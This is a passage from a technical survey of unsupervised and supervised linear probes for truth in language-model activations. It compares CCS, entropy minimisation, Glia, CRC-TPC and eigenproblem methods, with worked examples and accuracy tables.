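H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is 0.69 at p = 0.5, 0.33 at 0.9 and 0.06 at 0.99. Their loss is cross-entropy on the labelled examples plus λ times the entropy on the unlabelled ones. A decision boundary that cuts through a dense region leaves many points close to it, with outputs near 0.5 and high entropy. A boundary in a sparse region leaves few such points, so minimising entropy tends to move the boundary into a gap between clusters.

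Rewarding confidence works only if something limits the size of the weights. If the weight vector has length 2, a point at a distance of 0.1 from the boundary has a logit of 0.2 and an output of 0.55. With length 50, the logit is 5 and the output is 0.993. A probe with unlimited weights could therefore give confident outputs for every point, wherever its boundary lay. Grandvalet and Bengio add a penalty on large weights to prevent this.

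One test of entropy minimisation used logistic regression on data from two bell-shaped clusters in 50 dimensions, with 50 to 200 labelled examples and up to 100 times as many unlabelled ones. Averaged over 75 settings, entropy minimisation reduced the error from 14.9% to 14.1%, while a classifier trained with all the labels reached 10.4%. The unlabelled examples helped most when the classes were well separated.

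In another test, the true boundary ran through the middle of each cluster, so the gap between the clusters was misleading. Entropy minimisation did no harm there because cross-validation on the labelled examples set its weight, λ, close to zero. CCS lacks this protection because it gives the confidence term a fixed weight and has no labels for checking whether that weight should be lower.

Near p = 0.5, the entropy is about 0.69 − z²/8, where z is the logit. For centred activations and no bias, the average of z² is the variance along w, so when w starts small, minimising entropy moves it towards the top principal component. The CCS term rewards the absolute value of the logit instead of its square, but it pushes w in much the same direction. For small logits, adding the entropies of both outputs to the consistency term gives −(z+ − z−)²/16 plus a constant. Minimising this loss would at first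 maximise the variance of the differences within pairs, which is the criterion of CRC-TPC.

### The need for balance

When there are no labels at all, low entropy is not enough. Gomes, Krause and Perona, in *Discriminative Clustering by Regularized Information Maximization*, pointed out in 2010 that a classifier can lower its entropy by removing decision boundaries, until every example falls into one class. Their objective therefore adds a reward for balance:

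H(average output) − average H(output) − λ‖w‖².

The difference between the first two terms estimates the mutual information between the input and the predicted class, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If a probe outputs 0.99 for every example, both terms are 0.06 and the difference is zero. If it outputs 0.99 for half the examples and 0.01 for the rest, the average output is 0.5 and the difference is 0.69 − 0.06 = 0.63. The last term penalises large weights.

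CCS has no separate balance term, but its consistency term and centring serve a similar purpose. When every pair satisfies the consistency term, the average output over all the activations is exactly 0.5. Centring without a bias helps only partly, because it balances the logits and not the number of examples on each side, as in the earlier example with nine "Yes" answers in ten.

Gomes and colleagues can also replace the even split with any expected proportion. CCS has no comparable setting. It would be useful for monitoring because, as Canavan and colleagues note, most of the available examples in a search for malicious code are likely to be benign.

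### What a linear probe needs

For linear models, Zhang and Boykov (2023) proved in *Discriminative Entropy Clustering and its Relation to K-means and SVM* that rewarding decisive predictions maximises the margin, the distance between the boundary and the points nearest to it. This helps a truth probe only if true and false activations lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary with few points near it. The probe must also be able to place its boundary in that gap. If the activations are centred and the probe has no bias term, the boundary has to pass through their mean, which lies inside the larger cluster when the classes are very uneven.

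Grandvalet and Bengio had more examples than dimensions in all their artificial tests, so the idea of a sparse region needs care when a probe is trained on a few hundred pairs in thousands of dimensions. Such a probe can separate the points in almost any way, and there are empty regions everywhere. The possible boundaries still differ in how large a weight they need to produce the same logits. If the points lie at ±8 along a direction, a weight of 0.5 gives logits of ±4. If they lie at ±0.1, the same logits require a weight of 40. Gradient descent from small weights reaches the first solution much sooner, and a penalty on the weights would also favour it.

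In practice, rewarding confidence relies on the assumption that truth is among the most widely spread differences between the members of a pair. This seems to hold for simple factual statements and product reviews. The confidence term does not test whether it holds, and if another difference is more salient, the term pulls the probe towards that difference.

### A loss built around confidence

Scoville, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way*, dropped the consistency term and kept a modified confidence term. They call their collection of techniques Glia. Their probe computes a score s for each member of a pair and passes both through a softmax, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the two exponentials:

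P(x+) = e^(s+) / (e^(s+) + e^(s−)).

The two outputs then add up to one by construction. For two scores, this formula equals σ(s+ − s−), so the outputs depend only on the difference between the scores.

Their confidence term is min(P, 1 − P)^β, with β = 0.3, whereas CCS uses an exponent of 2. The exponent determines how strongly the loss keeps pushing already confident pairs. When the smaller output moves from 0.1 to 0.01, an exponent of 2 lowers the term by only about 0.01, from 0.01 to 0.0001, while an exponent of 0.3 lowers it from 0.50 to 0.25.

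A second term rewards Rényi entropy, a generalisation of the entropy above with an adjustable parameter α, set here to 0.7. Unlike Grandvalet and Bengio's penalty, this term pulls the outputs back towards 0.5. Scoville and colleagues say that without it the probabilities collapse to 0 and 1, but they weight the confidence term ten times as heavily as the entropy term. With these weights, the two terms for a single pair add up to about 7.4 at P = 0.5, 4.6 at P = 0.1 and 2.4 at P = 0.01, and the total keeps falling to zero as P does. The entropy term can therefore weaken the push towards certainty at the published settings, but it should not stop it.

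Before the unsupervised training begins, they briefly train the probe with ordinary cross-entropy on the activations of the two answer labels themselves, marking one as 1 and the other as 0. This step, which they call symmetry breaking, decides which answer means "true". They also replace bare labels such as "Yes" and "No" with descriptions such as "Right to audit" and "No right to audit". Finally, they train nine probes and keep the most confident one, measured by the sum of |P − 0.5| over the examples. This worked better than letting the nine vote.

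The tests covered film and product reviews, 38 tasks on clauses in legal contracts (the CUAD dataset) and 16 on legal issues in online posts (Learned Hands). The table shows F1 scores averaged over these three groups of tasks. F1 combines the share of flagged examples that are correct with the share of positives found.

| Base model | Prompting | CCS | Glia, sign chosen with labels | Glia, symmetry breaking | Supervised ceiling |
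|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63.5 | 69.7 | 92.3 | 92.2 | 96.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 58.6 | 53.6 | 84.5 | 74.2 | 95.4 |
| DeBERTa | not tested | 58.7 | 72.4 | 67.3 | 92.2 |

With Mistral-7B, the method scored slightly higher than Llama-3.1-405B, a model about 55 times as large, which scored 92.0. Symmetry breaking was less dependable. On the online posts, Llama-3-8B scored 78.3 when labels fixed the sign and 51.2 when symmetry breaking did. The length of this preliminary training also varied by model, from 32 passes for Mistral-7B to 1,024 for DeBERTa, and it is unclear how to choose it without labels.

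The new loss explains only part of the improvement. When Scoville and colleagues restored the CCS loss and changed nothing else, the score on the contract tasks fell from 93.4 to 92.1 with Mistral-7B and from 80.1 to 69.6 with Llama-3-8B. CCS as originally described scored 69.0 and 51.2 respectively, so nearly all of the improvement for Mistral-7B came from the other changes. Going back to the bare labels lowered Mistral-7B's score by 6.9 points, compared with 1.3 for going back to the CCS loss. The prompts for both legal datasets also contained six worked examples with correct answers, so the method still used some labels.

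It is also uncertain how much of this would carry over to a linear probe. Scoville and colleagues used probes with two hidden layers, which can draw curved boundaries, so their scores do not show that a single direction separates the classes. They report that a linear output before the softmax did not give good predictions, and they squashed the scores into a fixed range instead. They also generally trained and tested on the same unlabelled examples, whereas a monitor has to judge new ones.

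### The price is calibration

A probe is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 60% of the answers it rates at 0.6 are correct. Confidence terms work against calibration. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 60% for "Yes" and 40% for "No". The outputs 0.6 and 0.4 are consistent, but their confidence loss is 0.4² = 0.16. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 reduce it to 0.01, and the loss keeps falling as the outputs become more extreme.

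Unlike a loss computed without labels, cross-entropy with labels penalizes confident mistakes. If 60% of the answers in a group are correct, the expected loss is 0.67 when the probe outputs 0.6 for each answer and 0.98 when it outputs 0.9.

For a pair whose logits are equal and opposite, multiplying the weights by any number above one lowers the CCS loss without changing the answer. For example, outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 have logits of about ±0.41. Doubling the weights changes the outputs to 0.69 and 0.31, and a tenfold increase gives 0.98 and 0.02. A trained probe's apparent confidence therefore depends largely on how long it was trained and on any penalty on the weights. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of the pairs, so accuracy and AUROC can be good even if the probabilities are poorly calibrated. If labels are available, Platt scaling can calibrate the probabilities after training.

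Burns and colleagues also interpret the confidence term as expressing the law of excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or false. The law doesn't require a model to be confident about which. Before a coin toss, 0.5 is the right probability for "This coin will land heads", even though the statement will turn out to be either true or false. The method of Burns and colleagues is for questions with well-defined answers, but a model may not know those answers. Canavan and colleagues, who later tested methods on a mixture of mathematics and political value statements, want intermediate scores for the political statements, but the confidence term penalises such scores.

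Uncertain questions can also change the direction that the probe learns, because the confidence term has its largest gradient on the pairs where the probe's outputs are least confident. For outputs that add up to one, the magnitude of the gradient with respect to the logit is 2p(1 − p)², where p is the larger output. This is 0.19 at p = 0.6 and 0.018 at p = 0.9, about a tenfold difference. If many training questions have no clear answer, gradient descent will favour whatever feature splits them, whether or not it relates to truth. The auxiliary confidence loss for weak labels also rewards confident predictions, but the labels remain in its objective and counteract this effect.

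## Closed-form objectives that replace the two-term loss

The CCS loss favours high-variance directions only indirectly, and the result of minimising it can depend on the starting weights. Several other methods use objectives defined in terms of variances. For most of them, standard linear algebra finds the best direction exactly, without gradient descent or random starts.

### Pair sums and pair differences

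Suppose a pair has activations x+ = (3, 1) and x− = (3, −1), whose entries reflect topic and truth as in the previous section's example. Their sum is (6, 0) and their difference is (0, 2). Adding the activations doubles what the two versions share and cancels what is opposite in them, and subtracting does the reverse.

In real activations neither cancellation is complete, so the methods compare how much remains along each direction w of length one. Four averages over the training pairs are enough to describe all the methods:

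A = average of (w·x+)² + (w·x−)²

C = average of (w·x+)(w·x−)

D = average of (w·x+ − w·x−)²

S = average of (w·x+ + w·x−)²

Centring makes the average score zero, so A is the variance of the two members added together, C is their covariance, D is the variance of the differences and S is the variance of the sums. C is negative if the two members tend to have opposite scores, positive if they tend to have similar scores, and zero if their scores are unrelated. Multiplying out the squares gives

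D = A − 2C and S = A + 2C.

### The top principal component of the differences

CRC-TPC finds the direction with the largest D. In the expansion D = A − 2C, −2C rewards contrast within pairs, while A rewards variance of any kind. These correspond loosely to the consistency and confidence terms of CCS. Schouten and Bloem take the expansion from the work on VINC-S, a later method that weights such terms separately.

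Because A counts as much as −2C, a direction can win without any systematic contrast. Suppose that the activations have three uncorrelated entries:

- Truth is 1 or −1, and always opposite within a pair.
- Topic is 3 or −3, and always the same within a pair.
- Noise is 4 or −4, chosen independently for each member.

The table gives the averages along each axis.

| Axis | A | C | D | S | D/A | D − A |
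|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 2 | −1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Topic | 18 | 9 | 0 | 36 | 0 | −18 |
| Noise | 32 | 0 | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0 |

CRC-TPC picks the noise axis, where D is 32, compared with 4 for truth. Subtraction removes the topic, however large it is, but does not remove a feature that varies independently between the two members of a pair. The last two columns are the objectives of Schouten and Bloem's eigenproblems, and both are largest for truth.

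Despite this weakness, CRC-TPC did nearly as well as CCS in the original experiments. In their main comparison, Burns and colleagues report a mean accuracy over five models of 69.2% for CRC-TPC and 71.2% for CCS, though an appendix gives 70.1% for CRC-TPC. Its accuracy also varied somewhat more with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation across prompts of 4.7 points, compared with 3.2 for CCS. On T0, which they left out of the averages, CRC-TPC reached only 58.9%, while CCS reached 77.6%.

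### A search for two clusters

Burns and colleagues point out another problem with variance. A network can enlarge one direction in a layer and shrink it again in the next without any change in behaviour, so the size of a feature's variance need not mean anything. Their second variant, bimodal salience search, looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight groups. Let c be the difference within a pair, projected onto w. The loss is

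(variance of the negative c + variance of the other c) / variance of all c.

If the projected differences are −2, −2, 2 and 2, each group has zero variance and the loss is 0. If they are −3, −1, 1 and 3, each group has a variance of 1 and the total variance is 5, so the loss is 0.4. Multiplying all the values by ten changes neither result. A normal distribution centred on zero has a loss of about 0.73. In the three-axis example, the loss is 0 for truth and 0.44 for noise, so this method selects the truth axis.

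Unlike CRC-TPC, it has no closed-form solution. Burns and colleagues ran gradient descent from 20 random directions, making 20 passes over the data for each, and kept the direction with the lowest loss. Mean accuracy was 69.8%, or 70.2% in the appendix. The two variants differed most on T0, where this one reached 76.7%.

A loss that does not depend on scale has a drawback when there are fewer pairs than entries in an activation. A linear probe can then reproduce any labeling of the pairs, so each labeling has a direction with zero loss. Activations may vary so little along some of these directions that the pattern disappears on new questions.

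### The midpoint-displacement loss

In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) looked for a simpler objective that would find the same direction as CCS. CCS needs the two outputs of a pair to be far apart, so they reasoned that it should favour directions in which the logits differ. But the sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends, so logits of 5 and 7 give almost equal outputs (0.993 and 0.999), while logits of −1 and 1 give 0.27 and 0.73. The midpoint of the two logits must therefore stay near zero for the difference between them to have much effect.

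Their midpoint-displacement loss trades these two aims against each other:

L = (λ − 1)D + λS,

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and w has length one. Substituting the expansions of D and S shows what λ controls. Minimising L is the same as maximising

(1 − 2λ)A − 2C.

Changing λ changes how the objective treats variance but not how much it rewards contrast. At λ = 0 the objective is the same as CRC-TPC's. At λ = 1/2 the variance drops out, leaving only the covariance, which is the objective of the difference eigenproblem below. Above 1/2 the loss penalises variance. In the three-axis example, the objective favours the truth axis over the noise axis once λ exceeds about 0.47.

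For any fixed λ, the best w is an eigenvector of a symmetric matrix, so one could compute it directly. Fry and colleagues instead used gradient descent with ten random starts, which makes the comparison with CCS closer.

They tested the loss on five datasets, with activations from UnifiedQA, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. For each combination of dataset and model, they ran two searches over λ, one for the highest accuracy on the training set and one for the direction most similar to that of CCS. Training used no labels in either search, but the first search used the correct answers to compare values of λ. The table shows accuracy on held-out questions, averaged over the datasets.

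| Activations | CCS (%) | λ chosen to resemble CCS (%) | λ chosen for accuracy (%) | CRC-TPC (%) | Supervised probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA encoder | 68.6 | 69.0 | 74.1 | 73.8 | 88.4 |
| UnifiedQA decoder | 83.1 | 82.0 | 81.8 | 75.3 | 91.4 |
| DeBERTa | 77.4 | 78.6 | 87.4 | 86.1 | 91.4 |
| GPT-Neo | 55.1 | 57.6 | 59.0 | 57.4 | 75.8 |
| Mean | 71.1 | 71.8 | 75.6 | 73.1 | 86.7 |

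Fry and colleagues claim only tentatively that their loss is more accurate than CCS, with good reason, because four of the 20 combinations account for nearly all of its 4.5-point advantage. These are BoolQ (yes-no questions about a passage) with the UnifiedQA encoder, BoolQ and AG News (news topics) with DeBERTa, and IMDb reviews with GPT-Neo. The search chose a λ of about 0.1 for the last and λ = 0 for the other three, where CRC-TPC therefore does just as well without any labels. On BoolQ with the UnifiedQA encoder, for example, CCS scored 52%, while both the new loss and CRC-TPC scored 78%.

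CRC-TPC isn't always better, though. With the UnifiedQA decoder, it was 77% accurate on Amazon reviews, compared with 94% for CCS. There the search chose λ = 0.71, and accuracy rose to 94.5%. The tuned loss is more accurate on average partly because the search uses labels to choose when the loss should behave like CRC-TPC. Someone without labels would have to fix λ in advance, and Fry and colleagues leave an unsupervised rule for choosing it to future work.

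The other search was for the λ that best reproduced the CCS direction. This λ was at least 0.9 in every case and usually above 0.97. The resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 with CCS directions, compared with 0.17 for CRC-TPC and 0.02 for random directions. CCS directions from different random starts had a similarity of 0.78 with one another.

The small number of training pairs probably reconciles this with the finding that the confidence term pulls CCS towards high variance, even though the loss penalises variance when λ is above 1/2. With 600 pairs and activations of 1,024 entries, S is zero along at least 424 independent directions, so even a weight of 0.02 on D is enough to select the one with the largest variance. Near λ = 1, minimising the loss is in effect the same as restricting the choice to consistent directions and then maximising variance among them. At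 exactly λ = 1, variance no longer affects the choice, which leaves a linear version of the consistency-only probe that failed in the ablation.

### The difference and ratio eigenproblems

Schouten and Bloem turn relative contrast consistency into an objective with an exact solution by linear algebra. They also measure pair differences relative to the variation in activations, since a direction with large pair differences is uninteresting if the activations vary just as much along it.

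They compare the variances in two ways. The difference eigenproblem finds the direction with the largest D − A, and the ratio eigenproblem finds the one with the largest D/A. In matrix form, let M_D be the average of (x+ − x−)(x+ − x−)ᵀ over the pairs and M_A the average of x+x+ᵀ + x−x−ᵀ. The two problems are

(M_D − M_A)w = μw

and

M_D w = ωM_A w.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. Here the eigenvalues μ and ω equal D − A and D/A, respectively, along their eigenvectors, so the probe uses the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Each problem also gives the remaining eigenvectors as further directions, in descending order of eigenvalue.

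The objectives become simple in terms of the covariance:

D − A = −2C and D/A = 1 − 2C/A.

The difference version keeps only the part of CRC-TPC's objective that rewards contrast. The ratio version divides this part by the variance, which puts every direction on the same scale. A ratio of 2 means the two members always have exactly opposite scores, 1 means their scores are unrelated, and 0 means their scores are always equal.

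The direction with the smallest relative sums is also the direction with the largest relative differences, since S − A = 2C and S/A = 2 − D/A. Schouten and Bloem also derive the difference version from a geometric condition: the best w is the one for which a mirror through the origin, perpendicular to w, maps each member of a pair as closely as possible onto the other.

The difference and ratio versions can disagree when the unwanted feature has a large variance and is weakly anticorrelated between the two members of a pair. In the three-axis example, suppose the noise of the two members has a correlation of −0.2. Then C is −3.2 along the noise axis and D − A is 6.4, which is larger than the 2 along the truth axis, so the difference version picks noise. The ratio along the noise axis is 1.2, so the ratio version still picks truth. Dividing by the variance removes the difference version's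 preference for salient features.

That preference can be useful, however, when there are few pairs. All the directions along which S is zero but the activations vary at all then tie at the maximum ratio of 2, so a feature of size 0.01 that happens to be opposite in every training pair ties with truth. The difference version breaks such ties in favour of the more widely spread feature. To avoid them in the ratio version, one would have to reduce the activations to their leading principal components, or add a small constant to the variances, before solving the ratio problem.

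### Accuracy on nine datasets

Schouten and Bloem compared the methods on the activations and nine datasets from their test of random starts. The table shows the median accuracy of CCS over those starts. The closed-form methods need only one run.

| Dataset | CCS, answer word (%) | CRC-TPC (%) | Difference (%) | Ratio (%) | CCS, full stop (%) | CRC-TPC (%) | Difference (%) | Ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
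| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92 | 56 | 93 | 94 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Cities and their countries | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 98 | 51 | 99 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 | 93 | 53 | 93 | 93 |
| IMDb film reviews | 87 | 87 | 87 | 87 | 88 | 87 | 89 | 88 |
| EntailmentBank | 86 | 82 | 84 | 86 | 93 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| SNLI | 86 | 77 | 82 | 73 | 85 | 81 | 87 | 87 |
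| COPA | 55 | 54 | 53 | 52 | 47 | 49 | 48 | 47 |
| RTE | 50 | 49 | 50 | 50 | 57 | 58 | 58 | 56 |

At the answer word, the choice of method makes little difference except on SNLI and EntailmentBank. At the full stop, CRC-TPC falls to between 51% and 56% on comparisons, cities and Amazon reviews, while both eigenproblem methods reach 93% to 99%.

These three failures closely resemble the example with the noise axis. For each dataset, Schouten and Bloem also tested the next four principal components of the differences. The second component classified the cities with 97% accuracy and the Amazon reviews with 92%, and the fourth classified the comparisons with 94%. Each dataset therefore had a component that tracked truth, but a component with more variance came first. Subtracting the variance of the activations moved the truth component to first place without using any labels.

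The eigenproblems therefore match CCS on the datasets where it is reliable. On the datasets where its accuracy varies with the starting point, they usually score between its best and worst runs, and on SNLI at the answer word both score below its median. Their advantage is that they always return the same direction for the same data. Every method stays close to chance on COPA and RTE.

Like CCS, the closed-form methods need centred activations and do not determine the sign of the direction. They also lack CCS's probability outputs, but this matters little because those probabilities are poorly calibrated. Fry and colleagues found that, on BoolQ, CCS gave more confident outputs with UnifiedQA's encoder than with its decoder, although its accuracy was 52% with the encoder and 98% with the decoder.

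### What the eigenvalues reveal about a dataset

One eigenvalue should be much larger than the others if the pairs differ in exactly one feature, and several should be large if the pairs differ in several. The eigenvalues therefore provide a way to check the data without labels, and CCS has no direct equivalent.

Schouten and Bloem plotted the ten largest eigenvalues of the difference version for each dataset, using activations at the answer word. The first eigenvalue was clearly larger than the rest for Amazon reviews, the first two stood out for COPA, and the values declined more gradually for SNLI. The spread was consistently wider on the datasets where CCS gave unreliable results, which supports Schouten and Bloem's explanation of why the starting point matters there.

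They followed up the result for COPA, whose questions ask which of two causes or effects is more plausible, by looking at the pairs whose two scores on the first eigenvector were furthest apart. One pair concerned a host who served dinner to his guests. The answer "His guests went hungry" scored 3.2 and "His guests were gracious" scored −2.3. In another, a scientist conducted an experiment, and the scores were 3.9 for fabricating her data and −2.9 for validating her theory. Unpleasant events scored high and pleasant ones scored low, whether or not the answer was plausible. When a woman filed a restraining order against a man, for example, the high score went to the correct answer, that he had stalked her. When the two answers had no clear difference in sentiment, such as a baby's mother picking him up or the baby crawling to her, both scores were close to zero.

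The direction thus tracked sentiment, which differs between the two answers in many COPA questions. The second eigenvector predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS run at 68%, so the model did represent something about plausibility, although the objective ranked that direction second.

In this case, principal components would have found everything the eigenproblem did. The second component of the plain differences reached 71% on COPA and 68% on RTE, where the first was at chance. The eigenvalues can show that the first direction may not be the only candidate, but they do not identify the right one, and Schouten and Bloem needed labels to measure the 70%. Without labels, a person would have to read the extreme examples for each direction and decide what it tracks. Even a single dominant eigenvalue only shows that the pairs isolate one feature, which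 might be the wrong one. Cluster normalisation instead tries to remove such distracting features before training any probe.

### Finding several features on purpose

The list of directions is also useful when a dataset is designed to vary more than one thing. Schouten and Bloem wrote four versions of each statement about a city. For Paris, these would be "Paris is in France", "Paris is in Japan", "Paris is not in France" and "Paris is not in Japan". They formed all six pairs of versions and solved the difference eigenproblem on the combined set.

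On held-out cities, the first eigenvector separated true statements from false ones. The second separated statements by whether they would be true without the word "not", and the third by whether they contained "not". The three directions were mutually perpendicular. This matches an earlier finding by Bürger and colleagues that truth and negation share a small subspace.

There are three directions partly because of the design, since any four points lie in a space of at most three dimensions once their average is subtracted. The informative results are that the same three directions worked for cities outside the training set and that each had a recognisable meaning.

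### Reading a feature or changing it

A direction can be used to classify activations, or to edit them by moving a false version to where the true version would be. Schouten and Bloem show that the best direction for classifying differs from the best direction for editing when truth and another feature are not perpendicular.

For example, suppose that truth moves an activation by ±(1, 0) and a shared topic moves it by ±(1, 1). All the differences within pairs lie along (1, 0), which is the direction for editing and the one CRC-TPC returns. Comparing the two members of a pair along this direction always gives the right answer, because the topic cancels. But a single true statement scores 2 on one topic and 0 on the other, while a false one scores 0 or −2, so a monitor that sees one statement at a time could not tell whether a statement scoring 0 is true or false. Along (1, −1), the topic has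 no effect, and every true statement scores 1 and every false one −1.

In this example, the ratio version returns (1, −1), the ideal direction for classification, whereas the difference version returns roughly (1, −0.62), a compromise. Schouten and Bloem hoped to find the two directions with separate methods, but could not because the eigenproblems for sums and differences always have the same eigenvectors. Accuracy on pairs would not reveal the problem in this example, since all three directions score 100%.

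### How much of the accuracy comes from the pairs

CRC-TPC has no separate consistency loss and still comes close to CCS, so the pairs are arguably responsible for most of the accuracy in the 2022 results. On this view, the essential step is to build inputs that differ in little except truth. After the activations are centred and subtracted, almost any method can easily find the intended direction. Fry and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their own comparison, in which five unsupervised objectives scored within five points of one another. These included two further losses based on the average size of the differences, which scored 73.6% and 72.6%.

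The original figures support this, though less strongly than they might seem to. CRC-TPC reached 97% of CCS's accuracy, but only about 91% of CCS's gain over the 50% expected from guessing. In Fry and colleagues' experiments, random directions averaged 63.9% accuracy, and CCS closed only about a third of the gap between a random direction and a supervised probe. The contrast pairs made it easy to do better than chance, but the unsupervised objectives were still much less accurate than the supervised probe.

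CRC-TPC still encourages consistency, because the −2C term in its objective rewards opposite scores within a pair. Its success shows that the particular formula with sigmoids and probabilities is unnecessary, but it doesn't establish whether the method would work without a reward for opposite scores.

The 2025 results count against the stronger version of the claim, that good pairs make the choice of objective unimportant. At the full stop, every method uses the same pairs for cities, but accuracy is 51% with CRC-TPC and 99% with either eigenproblem. CRC-TPC does better in Fry and colleagues' results on BoolQ, where it reaches 78% and CCS reaches 52%.

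The two sets of findings may differ partly because the activations come from different tokens. Burns and colleagues put the candidate answer at the end of the prompt and read the last token, which resembles Schouten and Bloem's answer-word setting. In that setting, the contrast is usually the largest difference within the pairs, and CRC-TPC does well in both studies. One token later, other differences can be larger, so the objective has to separate contrast from variance. The claim that the pairs account for most of a probe's performance probably holds when the contrast is already the largest difference.

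Contrast pairs contribute less when most of the correct answers are the same. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that this imbalance harms both CCS and other unsupervised methods based on contrast pairs. This is expected, since they all start with the same centring step.

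## Objectives for pairs whose correct order is known

In an oriented pair, the builder knows which member has the concept (x+) and which does not (x−). The average difference between x+ and x− is therefore informative. Unsupervised methods have to work with variances instead, because centring sets this average to zero. The known order also fixes the sign of the direction, and the loss needs no reward for confidence.

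### Four objectives

| Objective | Formula | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | w = μ+ − μ− | Noise is equally large in all directions | One pass over the data |
| Linear discriminant analysis | w = Σ⁻¹(μ+ − μ−) | Both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance Σ | Estimating and inverting a large matrix |
| Logistic regression | Minimise −ln σ(w·x+ + b) − ln(1 − σ(w·x− + b)) | The log-odds of the concept are a weighted sum of the entries | Repeated passes, but convex |
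| Pairwise logistic loss | Minimise −ln σ(w·(x+ − x−)) | The log-odds of the order are a weighted sum of the differences | The same, with half as many rows |

Here μ+ and μ− are the average activations of the two classes. The matrix Σ records how much each entry varies within a class and which entries vary together.

On pairs, the difference of means equals the average of x+ − x−, so anything the two members share cancels. Without pairing, shared features cancel only approximately. If the topic shifts one entry by 3 or −3 at random, it typically contributes about 0.4 to that entry of the difference when each class has 100 separate examples, and nothing when the data are 100 pairs that each share a topic.

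Discriminant analysis corrects the difference of means for noise by giving less weight to entries that vary a lot within a class and using correlated entries to cancel each other's noise. With 4,096 entries, the covariance matrix Σ has about 8.4 million distinct values, and 600 pairs are too few to make it invertible. The usual remedy is to add a constant to its diagonal. As the constant grows, the resulting direction approaches that of the difference of means.

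Logistic regression does not assume that each class is normally distributed. When the classes are normal with equal covariances and data is unlimited, it finds the same direction as discriminant analysis, as Marks and Tegmark (2023) prove in *The Geometry of Truth*. If a probe can separate the training examples perfectly, the weights grow without limit unless they are penalized. With equally large classes and zero starting weights, the first step of gradient descent moves w exactly along the difference of means, and later steps change its direction. Strong penalties and short training therefore keep the learned direction close to the difference of means.

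### Why the pairwise loss removes shared content

The pairwise loss, −ln σ(w·d), is the cross-entropy of a logistic regression without a bias whose input is the difference d = x+ − x− and whose label is 1. Every pair has the label 1, but without a bias the probe cannot output 1 for every input. Adding the reversed difference −d with the label 0 changes nothing, since its loss, −ln(1 − σ(−w·d)), is also −ln σ(w·d).

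The pairwise loss depends only on d, so anything the two members share cancels. For the earlier pair x+ = (3, 1) and x− = (3, −1), whose first entry reflects topic, the weights w = (1, 0.5) give logits of 3.5 and 2.5. Logistic regression without a bias has a loss of 0.03 + 2.58 = 2.61, mostly because the topic raises the negative member's logit. The pairwise loss is −ln σ(1) = 0.31. Setting the topic weight to zero lowers the logistic regression loss to 0.95 and leaves the pairwise loss at 0.31.

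This cancellation is a disadvantage when a monitor must judge one input at a time, because the pairwise loss provides no threshold and does not penalise a probe for reacting to topic. When truth moves activations by ±(1, 0) and a shared topic moves them by ±(1, 1), as in the earlier example, the pairwise loss trained from zero weights gives the editing direction (1, 0). Logistic regression on single activations must account for the topic, so it tends towards the classifying direction (1, −1).

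### Fitting correlated noise

Suppose the class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and within each class both entries have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The difference of means uses only the first entry. Its scores have a mean of 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. If the scores are normally distributed, it classifies 84.1% of examples correctly.

Discriminant analysis returns the direction (1, −0.8). The activation's second entry has the same mean in both classes, so by itself it carries no information about the concept, but it predicts the noise in the first entry. If a positive example has the activation (−0.2, −1.5), its first entry alone would misclassify it. Subtracting 0.8 × (−1.5) raises the score to 1, which classifies it correctly. Across all examples, this correction reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.6 and raises accuracy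 to 95.2%.

The table shows what happens if the correlation is different when the probe is used.

| Correlation at test time | Difference of means (%) | Discriminant analysis (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| 0.4 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| 0 | 84.1 | 78.3 |
| −0.8 | 84.1 | 72.1 |

With a correlation of −0.8, subtracting the second entry adds noise instead of removing it. A probe can thus gain accuracy by fitting correlations between irrelevant features in the training data, and lose more than it gained when those correlations change. Testing on a held-out part of the same dataset won't reveal this risk, because it has the same correlations.

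The difference of means, μ+ − μ−, ignores correlations within classes, but it includes any irrelevant feature whose average differs between the classes.

The pairwise loss can behave like either method here. If the two members of each pair have independent noise, it leads to (1, −0.8), as discriminant analysis does. If their noise is identical, it cancels, and training from zero weights leads to (1, 0).

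### Separating classes and changing behaviour

Researchers also use these directions for steering, adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. In the example, discriminant analysis gives the direction (1, −0.8), whose second entry cancels noise. Adding this direction to an activation also changes the activation's second entry, which has nothing to do with the concept.

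Marks and Tegmark tested both uses on Llama 2 models with simple true and false statements. For classification, the difference of means did worse than logistic regression and CCS in the 7-billion-parameter model, and about as well in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. To test steering, they asked a model whether a statement about a Spanish translation was true, and added each probe's direction to the activations at the end of the statement. The table shows the effect on false statements. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model's output favored "true" as strongly as it does for true statements.

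| Training data | Logistic regression, 13B | Difference of means, 13B | Logistic regression, 70B | Difference of means, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| The same, plus negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "x is larger than y" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| The same, plus "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

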